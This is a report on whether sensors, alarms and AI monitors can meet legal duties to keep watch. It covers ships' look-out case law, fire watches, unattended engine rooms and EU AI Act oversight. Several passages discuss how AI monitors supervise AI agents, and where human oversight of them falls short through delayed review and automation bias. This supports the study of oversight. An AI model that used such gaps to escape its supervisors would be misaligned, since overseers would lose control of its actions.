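# Whether automated monitoring can satisfy legal duties of look-out and human oversight

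## What a legal duty to watch consists of

Many laws require someone to keep watch. A ship must keep a look-out for danger, a driver must watch the road, and under the European Union's AI Act natural persons (human beings, not companies) must be able to oversee any high-risk AI system, meaning one in the categories on which the Act places its strictest duties. The older duties date from when only people could do the watching. Sensors, alarms and software now do much of it, and courts, regulators and legislators have had to decide whether an operator who relies on them has complied.

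A cargo ship might sail with nobody on the bridge, using cameras, radar and software to detect other vessels and steer clear of them. The international collision regulations require a proper look-out by sight and hearing. The equipment may well detect a fishing boat sooner than a tired officer would, but no officer has seen or heard anything. Similarly, a company might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, send emails and move money overnight while a second AI system checks each action and blocks some of them. An employee reads the log in the morning. Has the shipowner kept a look-out, and has the company overseen its agent?

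In this report, "look-out" means both the continuous watch a ship must keep for danger and the person who keeps it. Human oversight means that a person supervises an automated system and can understand it, intervene in it and stop it. Automated monitoring means that sensors or software detect events and raise an alarm or act, without a person watching continuously. An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews another AI system's actions or outputs and flags or blocks some of them. A named person is an identifiable person to whom a law or an organisation assigns the duty to watch.

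### The four tasks

A duty to watch consists of four tasks. Sensing means detecting signs of danger, such as smoke, a light on the horizon or an odd entry in a log. Appraising means working out what those signs mean and whether they require action. Intervening means taking that action. Answering for the result means accounting for what happened and bearing the consequences, which may be damages, a fine or the loss of a licence.

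Smoke alarms have long been an alternative to night guards, and a recent example from Britain shows that the job consists of several separate tasks. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017, many other blocks of flats turned out to have similar cladding. The standard British advice to stay put assumes that a fire will stay inside one flat. Residents of these blocks could no longer count on that, so owners had to be able to get everybody out at once. Many hired a "waking watch". According to Waltham Forest Council's *What is a waking watch?*, these guards patrol every floor and the outside of the building, assess any fire they find, call the fire brigade if necessary and help residents to leave.

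The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), the professional body of the UK fire services, stated in its *Guidance to support a temporary change to a simultaneous evacuation strategy* (2018) that a full evacuation depends on early detection with a warning to the occupants, and on management of the evacuation. For detection, it strongly recommended a common alarm, with detectors and sounders throughout the building, wherever the temporary strategy would last more than a short time, because an alarm is more reliable and more cost-effective than trained staff. To manage the evacuation, it still wanted people on site around the clock, with a team leader to call the fire service, direct residents to an assembly point and brief the fire crews.

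A smoke alarm does appraise, but crudely. It sounds whenever smoke passes a set level, whether the cause is burnt toast or a kitchen fire, and somebody still has to find out which.

Later editions reduced the human role. Under NFCC's *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance FAQs*, which accompany the third edition of 2020, a patrol working without an alarm has to be able to alert every resident and get the evacuation under way within 10 to 15 minutes. This target makes it easy to hand detection and warning to an alarm, since anyone can time an alarm against a patrol. In the fourth edition, *Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance* (2022), NFCC expected owners who could not repair at once to install alarms or other technology that would reduce or remove the need for a watch. It also opposed routine staffing for the evacuation itself where the risk did not justify it. The number of buildings in England known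 to have a waking watch fell from 773 in June 2021 to 288 in March 2022, according to NFCC's *New edition of the Simultaneous Evacuation Guidance (SEG) published* (2022), though repairs rather than new alarms may explain some of that fall.

Through all these changes, someone remained accountable for the result. English fire safety law places the duty to protect occupants on a "responsible person", who must see to both detection and evacuation. An owner who replaces the patrol with an alarm is still accountable if the alarm fails. The responsible person may be a company, so a legislator who wants a human being to be accountable has to provide for that separately. Several parties can also be accountable. The EU AI Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority.

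American fire codes do the reverse, using people as temporary substitutes for automatic systems. When a required fire protection system is out of service, Syracuse Fire Department's *Code Requirements* allows the fire code official to make the owner either evacuate the building or post an approved fire watch until the system works again. In Aurora, Illinois, the requirement applies once a system in an occupied building has been down for more than four hours, and City of Aurora's *Fire Watch Requirements* bars the person on watch from doing any other job during that time. In Seattle's residential buildings, Seattle Fire Department's *Fire Watch and Out of Service Fire Protection Systems* limits the patrol to common areas, so it will probably notice a fire inside a closed apartment later than a detector in the room would have.

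Shipping regulators have divided the work in much the same way. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a non-mandatory code for cargo ships that run autonomously or under remote control, and has invited governments to give effect to it from 1 July 2026. Paragraph 4.7 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. The division is an old one among engineers: Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that designers can automate into almost the same four classes. Set beside the alarm and the guard, it looks like this:

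| Task | Smoke alarm | Guard on patrol | IMO's "control action" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detects smoke wherever there is a detector | Sees or smells fire along the route | Acquiring information |
| Appraising | Compares the smoke level with a threshold | Judges how serious the fire is and who is in danger | Analysing information, making a decision |
| Intervening | Sounds a warning | Calls the fire service, helps people out | Carrying out an action |
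| Answering for the result | The responsible person answers | The guard answers to an employer, the responsible person in law | No counterpart |

The gap in the last row exists because engineers wrote their list to describe what a control system does, and answering for the result is not a step in a control process. The IMO text allows the "agent" that performs or supervises a control action to be a human or software, and paragraph 4.1 describes that agent as "responsible" for the action. For software, this can only mean that a designer has allocated the job to it, because a court cannot fine a program. The text deals with legal responsibility elsewhere, by providing that every such ship should have a human master.

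A remote operator, a qualified person who supervises or controls a ship or vehicle from somewhere else, may still do all the appraising while cameras do the sensing. Whether a person must be present is therefore a separate question from whether a person must be involved, although older rules often address both together.

### Taking part in a decision and supervising a process

Giving a task to a person does not settle whether the machine can act without them. Suppose a bank uses software to process loan applications. The software could draft each refusal and hold it until an employee signs, or it could send refusals out itself while an employee watches a screen and stops any that seem wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the employee who must sign to a gate and the one who can step in to a switch. If the employee does nothing, refusals go out only under the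 second arrangement.

Their definitions depend on that counterfactual. Someone is "in the loop", as engineers put it, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, so their involvement is constitutive. Someone is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, or halt the process, so their involvement is corrective. Baum and Laux point out that the scale of automation set out by Parasuraman and colleagues obscures this difference. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but it makes the person's contribution optional rather than necessary.

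A ship's look-out is a switch in this sense, because the ship keeps moving whether or not the look-out is awake. Most duties to watch work this way, so a breach can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Where a statute requires a human decision, the person is legally a gate even if the software could send the decision letter unaided, because the letter has no legal force without the person's signature. Baum and Laux cover this with the word "effective", so a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become.

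Requiring human approval does not by itself amount to oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who has been systematically prepared for the role and can consciously monitor the system and step in where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They concede that nobody has settled how much reduction is substantial. An employee who clicks "approve" on every refusal without reading it is not overseeing the system, even if the process cannot run without them. From this they argue that Article 14 of the AI Act, which demands effective oversight, may protect people better than Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording the restriction depends only on whether a human took part.

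The categories do not fit the legislation neatly. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer is never a necessary link in the decision. But Article 14 itself makes people a necessary link when a remote biometric identification system finds a match. At least two people must verify the match before anyone acts on it, as Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, notes in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, and their distinction is more useful for asking what a given rule requires than for describing what the rules have in common.

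How useful a switch is depends on when a person can use it. The employee who reads the AI agent's log in the morning can change its settings for the following night but cannot stop a payment that has already gone out. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous involvement, as opposed to synchronous involvement, in which the person can still act before the output takes effect. They add an anticipatory kind, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. A driver could not correct the braking as it happens but may be able to adjust its sensitivity, perhaps within a range fixed by law. Similarly, the human supervisors of an AI monitor that blocks actions in milliseconds can control its rules but have little control over individual cases.

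One person is often both gate and switch. The driver of a partly automated car is a gate because the car cannot set off until the driver enters a destination, and a switch because the driver must also supervise the steering. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because somebody who helps to run a process loses distance from it and becomes more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. They suggest adding a second overseer higher up, who reviews patterns across many decisions, or a design that shows the operator where an independent benchmark disagrees. The loss of distance can affect judgement as well as attention. A clinician who has worked for years with a warning system in intensive care may come to recognise dangerous patients by the system's own criteria, and is then poorly placed to spot those it misses.

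### How law adapts to a new machine

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts legal responses to new technology into three kinds: extending existing law, making new law and, rarely, rethinking the whole regime. A finer list is useful for duties to watch, because much of the change happens between a court's interpretation of existing wording and an entirely new statute.

- A court can read the old words by their purpose. In 1916 a federal court in Montana had to decide whether a statute on the forfeiture of wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas also covered automobiles, and decided that it did not. A reading by purpose could have gone the other way.
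- A regulator can accept an equivalent or grant an exemption. Equivalence admits another arrangement if it is at least as safe as the prescribed one, while an exemption lifts the requirement. When a ship meets a requirement of the SOLAS convention on safety of life at sea by way of the MASS Code, its SOLAS certificate should record the resulting equivalence or exemption.
- Lawmakers can write a deeming provision, under which a requirement counts as met when stated conditions hold, although nobody has literally met it. In Syracuse an owner must appoint a coordinator when a fire protection system is out of service, and an owner who appoints nobody counts as the coordinator.
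- A legislature can amend the text. Adding the word "automobile" would have reversed the result in Montana.
- Lawmakers can write a new code. The IMO produced the MASS Code because its existing instruments assume a minimum crew on board, and it left those instruments in force alongside.

Crootof and Ard observe that courts usually have to rely on analogy, while only designated lawmakers can write new rules. Crootof and Ard also distinguish a permissive stance, which allows a technology until somebody shows a need for restriction, from a precautionary one, which holds it back until somebody shows that it is safe. The choice of stance determines whether those who profit from the technology or those it may harm have to get the rules changed.

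Under equivalence, the operator has to do that work by showing that the machine does as well as the person. This is often feasible for sensing, as the fire chiefs' 10 to 15 minutes suggest. It is harder for appraising, because the cases that matter are rare and no two are alike. The comparison hardly makes sense for answering, because a camera cannot be liable for a collision, however well it performs in tests.

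When a judge reads a rule by its purpose, the result depends on which features of the old arrangement the judge thinks matter. Crootof and Ard call these the legally salient characteristics and stress that salience varies with the rule. For example, the fact that wagons and automobiles both have four wheels may matter under a statute on axles but is irrelevant to a speed limit. A judge who thinks the purpose of a look-out is to detect danger in time can treat a good enough camera as part of one, while a judge who thinks the purpose is to have a seafarer present, paying attention and able to act on what he sees will ask who was on the bridge.

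## The ship's look-out in the courts

Rule 5 of the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG), which took effect in 1977, contains the duty to keep a look-out. The MASS Code left COLREG in force, so the owner of an uncrewed cargo ship still has to comply with this rule. According to Margat and Stadermann in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, its drafters had a human crew in mind.

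### The wording of Rule 5

Rule 5 requires every vessel to maintain "a proper look-out" at all times. The look-out must be "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the circumstances and conditions. Its purpose is "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision".

Rule 5 places the duty on the vessel, not on the master or any other named person, so it sets no number or rank for look-outs and does not expressly require anyone to be on board. Separate crewing rules deal with those matters. Under Rule 2, nothing in the regulations exonerates a vessel, or its owner, master or crew, from the consequences of neglecting to comply with them, so an owner cannot defend a collision claim by showing that nobody in particular had the job of watching. However, the wording does not ensure that a person has that job.

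The regulations do not define "proper", and courts have had to do so. The words "as well as" add to the duty, so a ship with working radar must use it where appropriate and must also look and listen. Much therefore depends on whether a camera counts as sight or only as one of the other available means.

The last phrase of Rule 5 adds appraising. An officer who notices a light but does not work out where it is heading has sensed it without appraising it, and so has not yet done what the rule requires. Later rules cover action to avoid the collision, so Rule 5 itself covers only two of the four tasks, sensing and appraising.

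### Who counted as a look-out

Courts were deciding what made a look-out proper long before 1972, and several of the leading American cases come from the Great Lakes. In *The Genesee Chief* (1852), a steamer ran down the schooner *Cuba* on a starlit night. The men on the steamer had seen the schooner's light half an hour earlier, from four or five miles away, and the schooner was making no more than three miles an hour. The helmsman lost sight of the light for the last few minutes, had nobody near him to call to, and had to leave the wheel to ring the bell for reverse. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a proper look-out had to be well placed to see, close enough to the helmsman to exchange messages with him, and "exclusively employed" in watching other vessels. If a steamer with no look-out but its helmsman hit a sailing vessel, the Court would presume that the steamer was at fault unless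 its owner proved otherwise.

The U.S. Supreme Court also required the look-out to stand in a suitable place. In *St. John v. Paine* (1850), it ruled that the pilot-house of a steamer was no place to keep watch at night, and that a competent look-out belonged at the forward part of the ship. In 1852 the steamer *Atlantic* sank in Lake Erie after colliding with the *Ogdensburgh*. The *Atlantic*'s only look-out was the second mate, who was also in charge of the deck and had gone into the pilot-house to check the compass shortly before the other ship's lights came into view. In *Chamberlain v. Ward* (1858), the Court required "persons of suitable experience" who were properly stationed and actually watching, and held that an officer with so many other duties could hardly give the task his undivided attention. Ocean steamers usually posted two look-outs in addition to the officer, and the Court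 saw no reason why large lake steamers should do less. Both ships were at fault, so the owners shared the loss equally.

In *The Ottawa* (1865) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a proper look-out had to be a competent person other than the master and the helmsman. The steamer's owner had argued that the master himself was the look-out, standing in the wheel-house beside the helmsman, and his counsel produced a photograph to show that the wheel-house was less than twenty feet from the bow. The Court doubted that the master had been on deck at all, but held that his presence would have made no difference. It also preferred the forward deck to a higher position, since a man near the waterline was less likely to overlook a small, deeply laden boat. The schooner that the *Ottawa* sank had correctly given sensing and appraisal to different men. Her look-out reported a light, and the master went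 forward to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

*The Colorado* (1875) concerned how many crew a steamer needed on watch in dense fog. The steamer was crossing Lake Huron with one mate, one helmsman, one look-out and an engineer on watch, while the master slept on a lounge. When the danger became plain, the mate sent the look-out to help turn the wheel, which left nobody watching. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a watch on such a night had to be large enough to handle an emergency without calling the look-out away. The U.S. Naval Institute (1935) later reported that federal courts defined a look-out as a person "specially charged" with observing lights, sounds, echoes and obstructions, and that neither the officer of the deck nor the helmsman could properly do the job, even on a slow tug with a tow.

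A missing look-out did not always make the owner liable. The steamer *Farragut* was towing a canal boat lashed to its side when a cross-current threw the boat against a bridge pier, with the captain at the helm and the pier in plain sight. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1870 that the absence of a special look-out was irrelevant where a look-out could not have prevented the loss or where his absence clearly had nothing to do with it. It explained that a look-out's purpose was to discover unknown dangers. This reasoning might help the owner of an uncrewed ship that had breached Rule 5, who could try to prove from the recorded sensor data that no look-out would have seen the danger sooner.

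These cases come from one country's courts and do not bind courts elsewhere, and crewing rules now allow some departures from them. They are still useful because the Court gave its reasons: a helmsman cannot steer and watch at once, a wheel-house blocks the view, and a busy officer is distracted. A camera fixed at the bow has none of these problems. But the Court also required experienced "persons", at a time when only people could have done the work.

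The jurisdictional ruling in *The Genesee Chief* is a precedent for dropping a legal test when circumstances change. The U.S. Supreme Court had previously limited federal admiralty jurisdiction to tidal waters, following English practice. Tidal and navigable water were practically the same in England, but steamboats had opened thousands of miles of American lakes and rivers that had no tide. The Court concluded that the tide had only ever been a convenient test for navigable water, and abandoned it. An advocate for cameras could make the same argument about the human eye in Rule 5, but it would be harder to make because judges had created the tidal test themselves, whereas "sight and hearing" is the text of a treaty.

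### Radio and radar

Courts and regulators first had to decide how new equipment affected a crewed ship. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1932, two tugs towing coal barges up the American coast in March 1928 had lost two of the barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio weather forecasts would have warned the tugs to seek shelter, but neither had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts, not custom, decide what prudence requires. The case was about weather rather than other ships, but its reasoning extends to any device that would have revealed a danger in time.

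COLREG Rule 7 requires ships to make proper use of any working radar they have, including scanning at long range for early warning, and warns against drawing conclusions from scanty radar information. A ship can therefore be at fault either for leaving its radar off or for relying on it too much.

English courts dealt with the second kind of fault in *The Lady Gwendolen*. The ship carried stout for the brewer Guinness from Dublin to Liverpool, and in November 1961 it hit an anchored vessel in the Mersey in thick fog. The master was going at close to full speed and only occasionally looking at the radar. In 1965 the Court of Appeal refused to let the company cap its liability, as shipowners normally can, because its managers had neither noticed his habit of speeding in fog nor made sure he used the radar properly.

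American law also kept visual observation separate from electronic observation. When Congress enacted the corresponding rules for inland waters, the accompanying explanation stated that electronic observations such as radar were not meant to replace visual ones, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022). The article adds that US courts have held that only the human eye can put two ships "in sight" of each other. Under COLREG Rule 3, vessels are in sight only when one "can be observed visually" from the other. This matters because COLREG has one set of steering rules for ships in sight of one another and a different rule for ships that cannot see each other in restricted visibility.

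An uncrewed ship's infrared camera may pick out a vessel through fog, but Norton Rose Fulbright (2020), a law firm, takes the view that the two ships would still not be in sight of one another. The software would have to estimate whether a human eye could see the other vessel and follow the fog rule if not. This is inconvenient for designers, but it makes sense while crewed and uncrewed ships share the water, because both ships need to follow the same steering rules at the same time.

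Norton Rose Fulbright also discusses the 2015 collision between the container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra I* outside the port of Jebel Ali. The judge faulted *Ever Smart* for excessive speed, for keeping to the wrong side of the channel and for a poor visual look-out. Her master saw the tanker only when it switched on its deck lights, three seconds before the impact. *Alexandra I* had kept a poor look-out by ear, having misunderstood a radio conversation between port control and a tug. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court disagreed with the lower courts about which steering rule applied, but that appeal did not concern look-out. The firm also reports that, under existing case law, over-reliance on technology is not good seamanship.

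### A ship with nobody on board

No court had ruled on a collision between a crewed and an uncrewed ship when Norton Rose Fulbright wrote in 2020, so scholars have had to argue from the text. Some read "sight and hearing" as meaning human senses, while others read it as meaning two kinds of information, light and sound, which cameras and microphones can supply.

*Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* argues from the text of the collision regulations that a look-out requires human senses. Before 1972 the regulations had no separate duty to keep a look-out and provided only that nothing in them exonerated the master or crew from the consequences of neglecting one. The paper infers that the duty belongs to the master and crew, and that "vessel" in Rule 5 covers the seafarers on board together with their equipment. This is not very persuasive. The American version of the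 older clause, enacted by Congress in 1864, named the ship and the owner alongside the master and crew, and it dealt with who bears the consequences of neglect, not who must keep the look-out. When the drafters of 1972 moved look-out into its own rule, they made "every vessel" the subject.

He's practical arguments are stronger. Radar has blind zones, and rain, snow and waves can clutter its picture. A wooden fishing boat returns a weak echo. An operator ashore does not feel the weather and needs time to take over from the software when a situation is already developing. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, also quote Coito, who argued in 2021 that sensors had not yet overtaken the human eye or ear in providing a full appraisal. But objections of this kind lose force as the equipment improves, whereas He's argument about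 the text would apply even to a perfect camera.

Ringbom, whom Miyoshi and colleagues also quote, argues that the existing wording could accommodate more automation, provided that the equipment gives the person in charge of the ship an overview at least as good as a human look-out would. Margat and Stadermann report that Stępień and Trowers also think interpretation is enough, partly because COLREG does not define "sight" or "hearing". Stępień extends the point to Rule 13, under which a ship is overtaking if it can see only the other's sternlight. The rule does not specify that a person must see the light. Swain agrees that no rule categorically requires a crew on board, but concedes that an uncrewed ship can comply fully only if rules such as Rule 5 are read broadly.

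Zhou and colleagues are confident that computers can do the work of a look-out, but they still want Rule 5 amended to allow a watch by computer vision alone. These positions are consistent if a camera is one of the "available means", as they describe it. On that view, an uncrewed ship has excellent additional means but lacks the sight and hearing they are meant to supplement. The information reading avoids this problem by classifying the camera as sight. The wording allows both readings. The purpose clause favours the information reading, while the contrast between "sight and hearing" and everything else favours the human one, since people in 1972 would hardly have described any electronic device as the ship's hearing.

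Seafarers seem to want look-out on autonomous ships to combine numerical data with methods that resemble human senses. Miyoshi and colleagues surveyed 130 captains, officers and pilots in 2020 and 2021, and 102 chose this combination, while 14 chose numerical data alone and 14 chose human senses. Most respondents worked for two shipping companies, and Miyoshi and colleagues asked what the method should be, not what Rule 5 already allows. In keeping their own look-out, three-quarters of respondents said they would first want to establish whether an approaching ship was autonomous, and then navigate accordingly.

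Ringbom's condition assumes that a person is in charge and looking at the result. Classification societies, private bodies that certify ships on behalf of governments, have tried to turn this condition into engineering requirements. Margat and Stadermann report that the Norwegian society DNV requires a 360-degree view around the ship and, for a remote operator, images good enough to match what an officer could detect from a crewed bridge. They estimate that continuous video able to show objects five kilometres away would need about 150 megabits per second, more than they think a satellite link can carry even after compression. DNV itself calls such a stream challenging for a whole voyage. Until links improve, software on board has to choose what to send. The operator ashore then appraises a scene that the software has already filtered, and may never see a vessel that the software did not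 recognise.

Showing that the whole arrangement is as safe as a crewed bridge may not settle the legal question. SOLAS accepts equivalence, but MarineLink doubts that COLREG does. COLREG's exemptions are narrow, covering vessels of special construction or purpose that cannot carry the prescribed lights, shapes and sound signals. If "sight and hearing" means human senses, even an owner with an outstanding camera system would need COLREG to be amended. The IMO's review of existing rules concluded that interpretations or equivalences might be enough for automated ships with seafarers on board, but that COLREG should be amended for ships without them.

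### Whistles, fog-horns and radio calls

Hearing is probably the harder half of the duty to automate, although most of the debate is about cameras. In fog a sound may be the only sign of another ship, and its meaning can depend on the number of blasts. The sailing ship that the *Colorado* sank was sounding two blasts on her fog-horn, which on the lakes meant that she was on the starboard tack. The horn carried for about half a mile. The look-out and the mate of the *Colorado* heard a single blast when the ships were already close, and the mate ordered the helm to port. He then heard both blasts and ordered it hard the other way, too late. Microphones might have caught the second blast, but the software would also have had to group the two blasts as one signal and interpret it.

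COLREG similarly assigns meanings to whistle signals. One short blast, for example, means that the ship is altering course to starboard. Margat and Stadermann note that DNV requires uncrewed ships to detect and recognise these signals. The task is at least well defined, because the list of signals is short.

In US waters a power-driven vessel of 20 metres or more must carry a radiotelephone, and its watchkeeper must announce his intentions when necessary. According to MarineLink, American courts have consistently treated a failure to monitor the radio and answer calls as a basis for liability, and in 2022 it was still unclear whether speech recognition would satisfy them. Software would have to understand the words, work out who was speaking to whom, and interpret the exchange correctly. The officers of *Alexandra I* heard the conversation between port control and the tug and drew the wrong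 conclusion from it. Software would sometimes also have to reply or agree a manoeuvre, which goes beyond keeping a look-out. Standardised digital messages would remove some of the ambiguity, as Norton Rose Fulbright suggests, but an autonomous ship would still have to understand older vessels that communicate by voice.

Radio also weakens the strictest human-senses reading. An officer on an ordinary bridge hears other ships' calls through a loudspeaker, and the English judge still counted mishearing one as a failure of look-out by ear. If listening through a loudspeaker on the bridge counts as hearing, it is hard to see why an operator ashore listening to the same call would not also be hearing it, provided it is relayed promptly. Software that listens and answers by itself is different because no person hears the call.

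## Two attempts to remove watchkeepers from ships

Rule 5 leaves crew numbers to separate rules, which shipowners have tried to relax in the engine room and on the bridge by using better equipment. Many cargo ships are now allowed to leave the engine room unstaffed at night. The IMO also let some ships try a night bridge watch with a single officer and no separate look-out, but it ended the trials. The rejected bridge change was the smaller of the two, since it would have kept a qualified officer awake at the controls, while the accepted change leaves the engine room empty for hours.

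### Engine rooms with nobody in them

Engineers used to stand watch beside the machinery around the clock. In the 1960s classification societies began to approve ships whose engine rooms were empty for part of the day, and in 1981 the IMO added rules for "periodically unattended machinery spaces" to SOLAS, as part E of chapter II-1. Typically the engineers work in the space by day and leave it unattended at night when the ship is on the open sea.

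Under Regulation 46, the arrangements must make the ship as safe, in all sailing conditions including manoeuvring, as a ship whose machinery spaces are manned. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, must also satisfy itself that the equipment is reliable and that the crew will inspect and test it regularly. The ship must carry documents showing that it is fit to sail this way.

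Regulation 46 gives no figure for the safety of a manned engine room, so an owner has no benchmark for an unattended one. The regulations that follow instead list equipment, including fire detectors, bilge water sensors, engine controls on the bridge and a standby generator that starts automatically. For a cargo ship, showing that an unattended engine room is as safe as a manned one largely means fitting and testing this equipment. For a passenger ship, the flag state must consider separately whether to allow an unattended engine room at all, and whether to set further requirements.

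Suppose a pump supplying lubricating oil to the main engine fails at three in the morning. A sensor detects the falling pressure, and the control system starts the standby pump and raises an alarm to report the change-over. If the pressure keeps falling, a safety system can shut down the engine. Regulation 52 requires automatic shutdown where a serious malfunction creates an immediate danger, but it allows automatic shutdown of the propulsion only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. The drafters presumably set this limit because a ship without power cannot steer away from hazards.

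Under regulation 51 the alarm sounds in the engine control room, where a display identifies the fault, although nobody may be there to hear it. It also sounds in the engineers' common rooms and in at least one engineer's cabin, which the engineers select with a switch. The officer on the bridge gets an alarm too if the fault needs his attention, for example because the ship is about to lose speed. The duty engineer goes down to the engine room, accepts the alarm and deals with the fault. If nobody attends to the alarm within a limited time, the system sets off the general engineers' alarm, which must be clearly audible throughout their accommodation. The fault stays on the display until somebody has corrected it, even after the alarm has been accepted.

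The equipment therefore does all the sensing, compares the readings with set limits, and takes the first protective step. A person still has to work out why the pressure fell and decide whether the ship can carry on.

The law still treats that person as being on watch. Under the code attached to the STCW Convention, the IMO's treaty on the training and watchkeeping of seafarers, an engineering watch can mean a period of responsibility during which the engineer need not be in the machinery space. The engineer must be immediately available and on call, and go there when necessary. An engineer asleep in a cabin with a working alarm is legally keeping a watch, so the definition comes close to a deeming provision.

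IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the mandatory part of the code, entitles watchkeepers to at least ten hours' rest in any 24-hour period. It also requires compensatory rest for seafarers on call for an unattended machinery space if call-outs disturb their normal rest period.

Some of the engineers' watching also moved to the bridge, and an owner can leave the engine room empty partly because somebody elsewhere on the ship is always awake. Under the same standards, officers must check the controls for the unmanned machinery before they take over the watch, and regularly check during it that the controls, alarms and indicators work. The master must consider this equipment when deciding how many people the bridge needs.

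### The officer alone at night

In November 1973, a year after the collision regulations were adopted, IMO's *Recommendation on Basic Principles and Operational Guidance Relating to Navigational Watchkeeping* (1973) gave governments guidance on staffing the bridge. It repeated the wording of Rule 5 and added to the look-out's duties. As well as collisions, the look-out had to watch for stranding and other hazards, and for ships or aircraft in distress, shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris. The look-out had to be able to give the task full attention. The helmsman could not double as look-out, except on small vessels with a clear view all round from the wheel. The bridge could never be left unattended.

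The recommendation allowed one reduction in the number of people on watch. The officer of the watch, who is in charge of the bridge while the master is elsewhere, could sometimes be the only look-out in daylight. The officer had to assess the situation carefully each time and establish "without doubt" that it was safe. This was already more permissive than the older American cases, in which the U.S. Supreme Court had thought an officer in charge of the deck too busy to keep a proper look-out.

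The STCW standards turned this advice into binding conditions. An officer may be the sole look-out in daylight only if, each time, the officer has made that assessment and taken full account of the weather, visibility, traffic, nearby dangers and any traffic separation scheme, and can summon help to the bridge immediately. The master must consider the state of the radar and whether the ship has automatic steering when deciding the size of the watch. Equipment can therefore affect the number of people on watch, but the bridge must never be unattended.

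Unlike the engineer, the officer in charge of the navigational watch cannot be on call. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999) follows the STCW Convention in requiring these officers to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom.

The 1973 recommendation and the STCW standards permit a solo watch in daylight but do not expressly prohibit one at night, leaving the reader to infer the prohibition. In 1991 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee issued a circular, MSC/Circ.566, allowing ships to test a night watch with the officer as sole look-out.

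Few figures from the trials are available. AJOT, a transport trade journal, reports that about thirty ships took part in the initial trials, and that the results indicated "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the usual night watch. The article gives no accident counts, hours sailed or comparison group. It centres on a statement by Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells look-out systems for ships and wants the trials to resume.

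The IMO then changed its mind more than once. According to AJOT, the Committee issued MSC/Circ.733 in June 1996, calling on governments to discontinue the trials indefinitely. An undated trade report, MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, says that the trials had been dropped "last year" under pressure from several member states, but that a later IMO meeting had agreed to continue them until the end of 1997, after which members would reconsider amending the STCW Convention. The two accounts are consistent if MarineLink was writing in 1997. In 1998 the Committee reported in MSC/Circ.867 that some administrations had found solo night watches at least as safe but that a majority remained concerned, and the convention was not changed.

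National authorities were more direct. In May 2000, after a container ship sank in British waters, losing its cargo and spilling oil, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) issued a warning titled *Look-out During Periods of Darkness and Restricted Visibility*. It strongly advised against sailing with the officer as sole look-out in the dark, and added that doing so might, depending on the circumstances, expose the owner and master to prosecution. That careful wording reflects the gap in the STCW text. Elsewhere the MCA has called the practice "dangerous and irresponsible".

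The Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, have since asked the IMO to revoke all three circulars. According to AJOT, a paper of March 2023 argued that new detection technology "may possibly surpass human detection capabilities", a much more cautious claim than that of Groke's chief executive, who said technology has disproven the old safety concerns. The sponsors say the ban on trials holds back testing of autonomous ships. They rely on regulation I/13 of the STCW Convention, which lets governments authorise trials of alternative methods that are at least as safe as the prescribed ones. Liberia supported solo night watches in a separate paper.

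The Maritime Safety Committee told its sub-committee on training and watchkeeping to treat the papers as a priority at its February 2025 meeting. IMO's summary of that meeting, *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025), does not mention the circulars or solo watches. Nor does DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)*, although it reports an agreement that regulation I/13 should also apply to trials of autonomous ships. Both summaries are short, so these omissions do not show that the sub-committee left the circulars in place. If it did, the position is awkward, because a government could authorise a trial of a highly automated ship under the general rule while a circular instructed it not to let one officer stand a night watch alone.

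Any change to the look-out rules is probably years away. Williams (2025), who followed the session for the leisure-boat industry, reports in *IMO Meeting Report* that the IMO had found more than 500 gaps in the STCW Convention and Code and had postponed the end of its review from 2027 to early 2031. The amendments would take effect some time after that. According to DNV, drafting will start with the chapters on the deck and engine departments. The look-out rules are in a later chapter.

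### The bridge watch alarm

A second person on the bridge can notice that the officer has fallen asleep. Since the trials ended, the IMO has required ships to carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system, which does part of this job. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), dates the first mandate to June 2009 and describes the system's aim as monitoring bridge activity and detecting an incapacitated operator.

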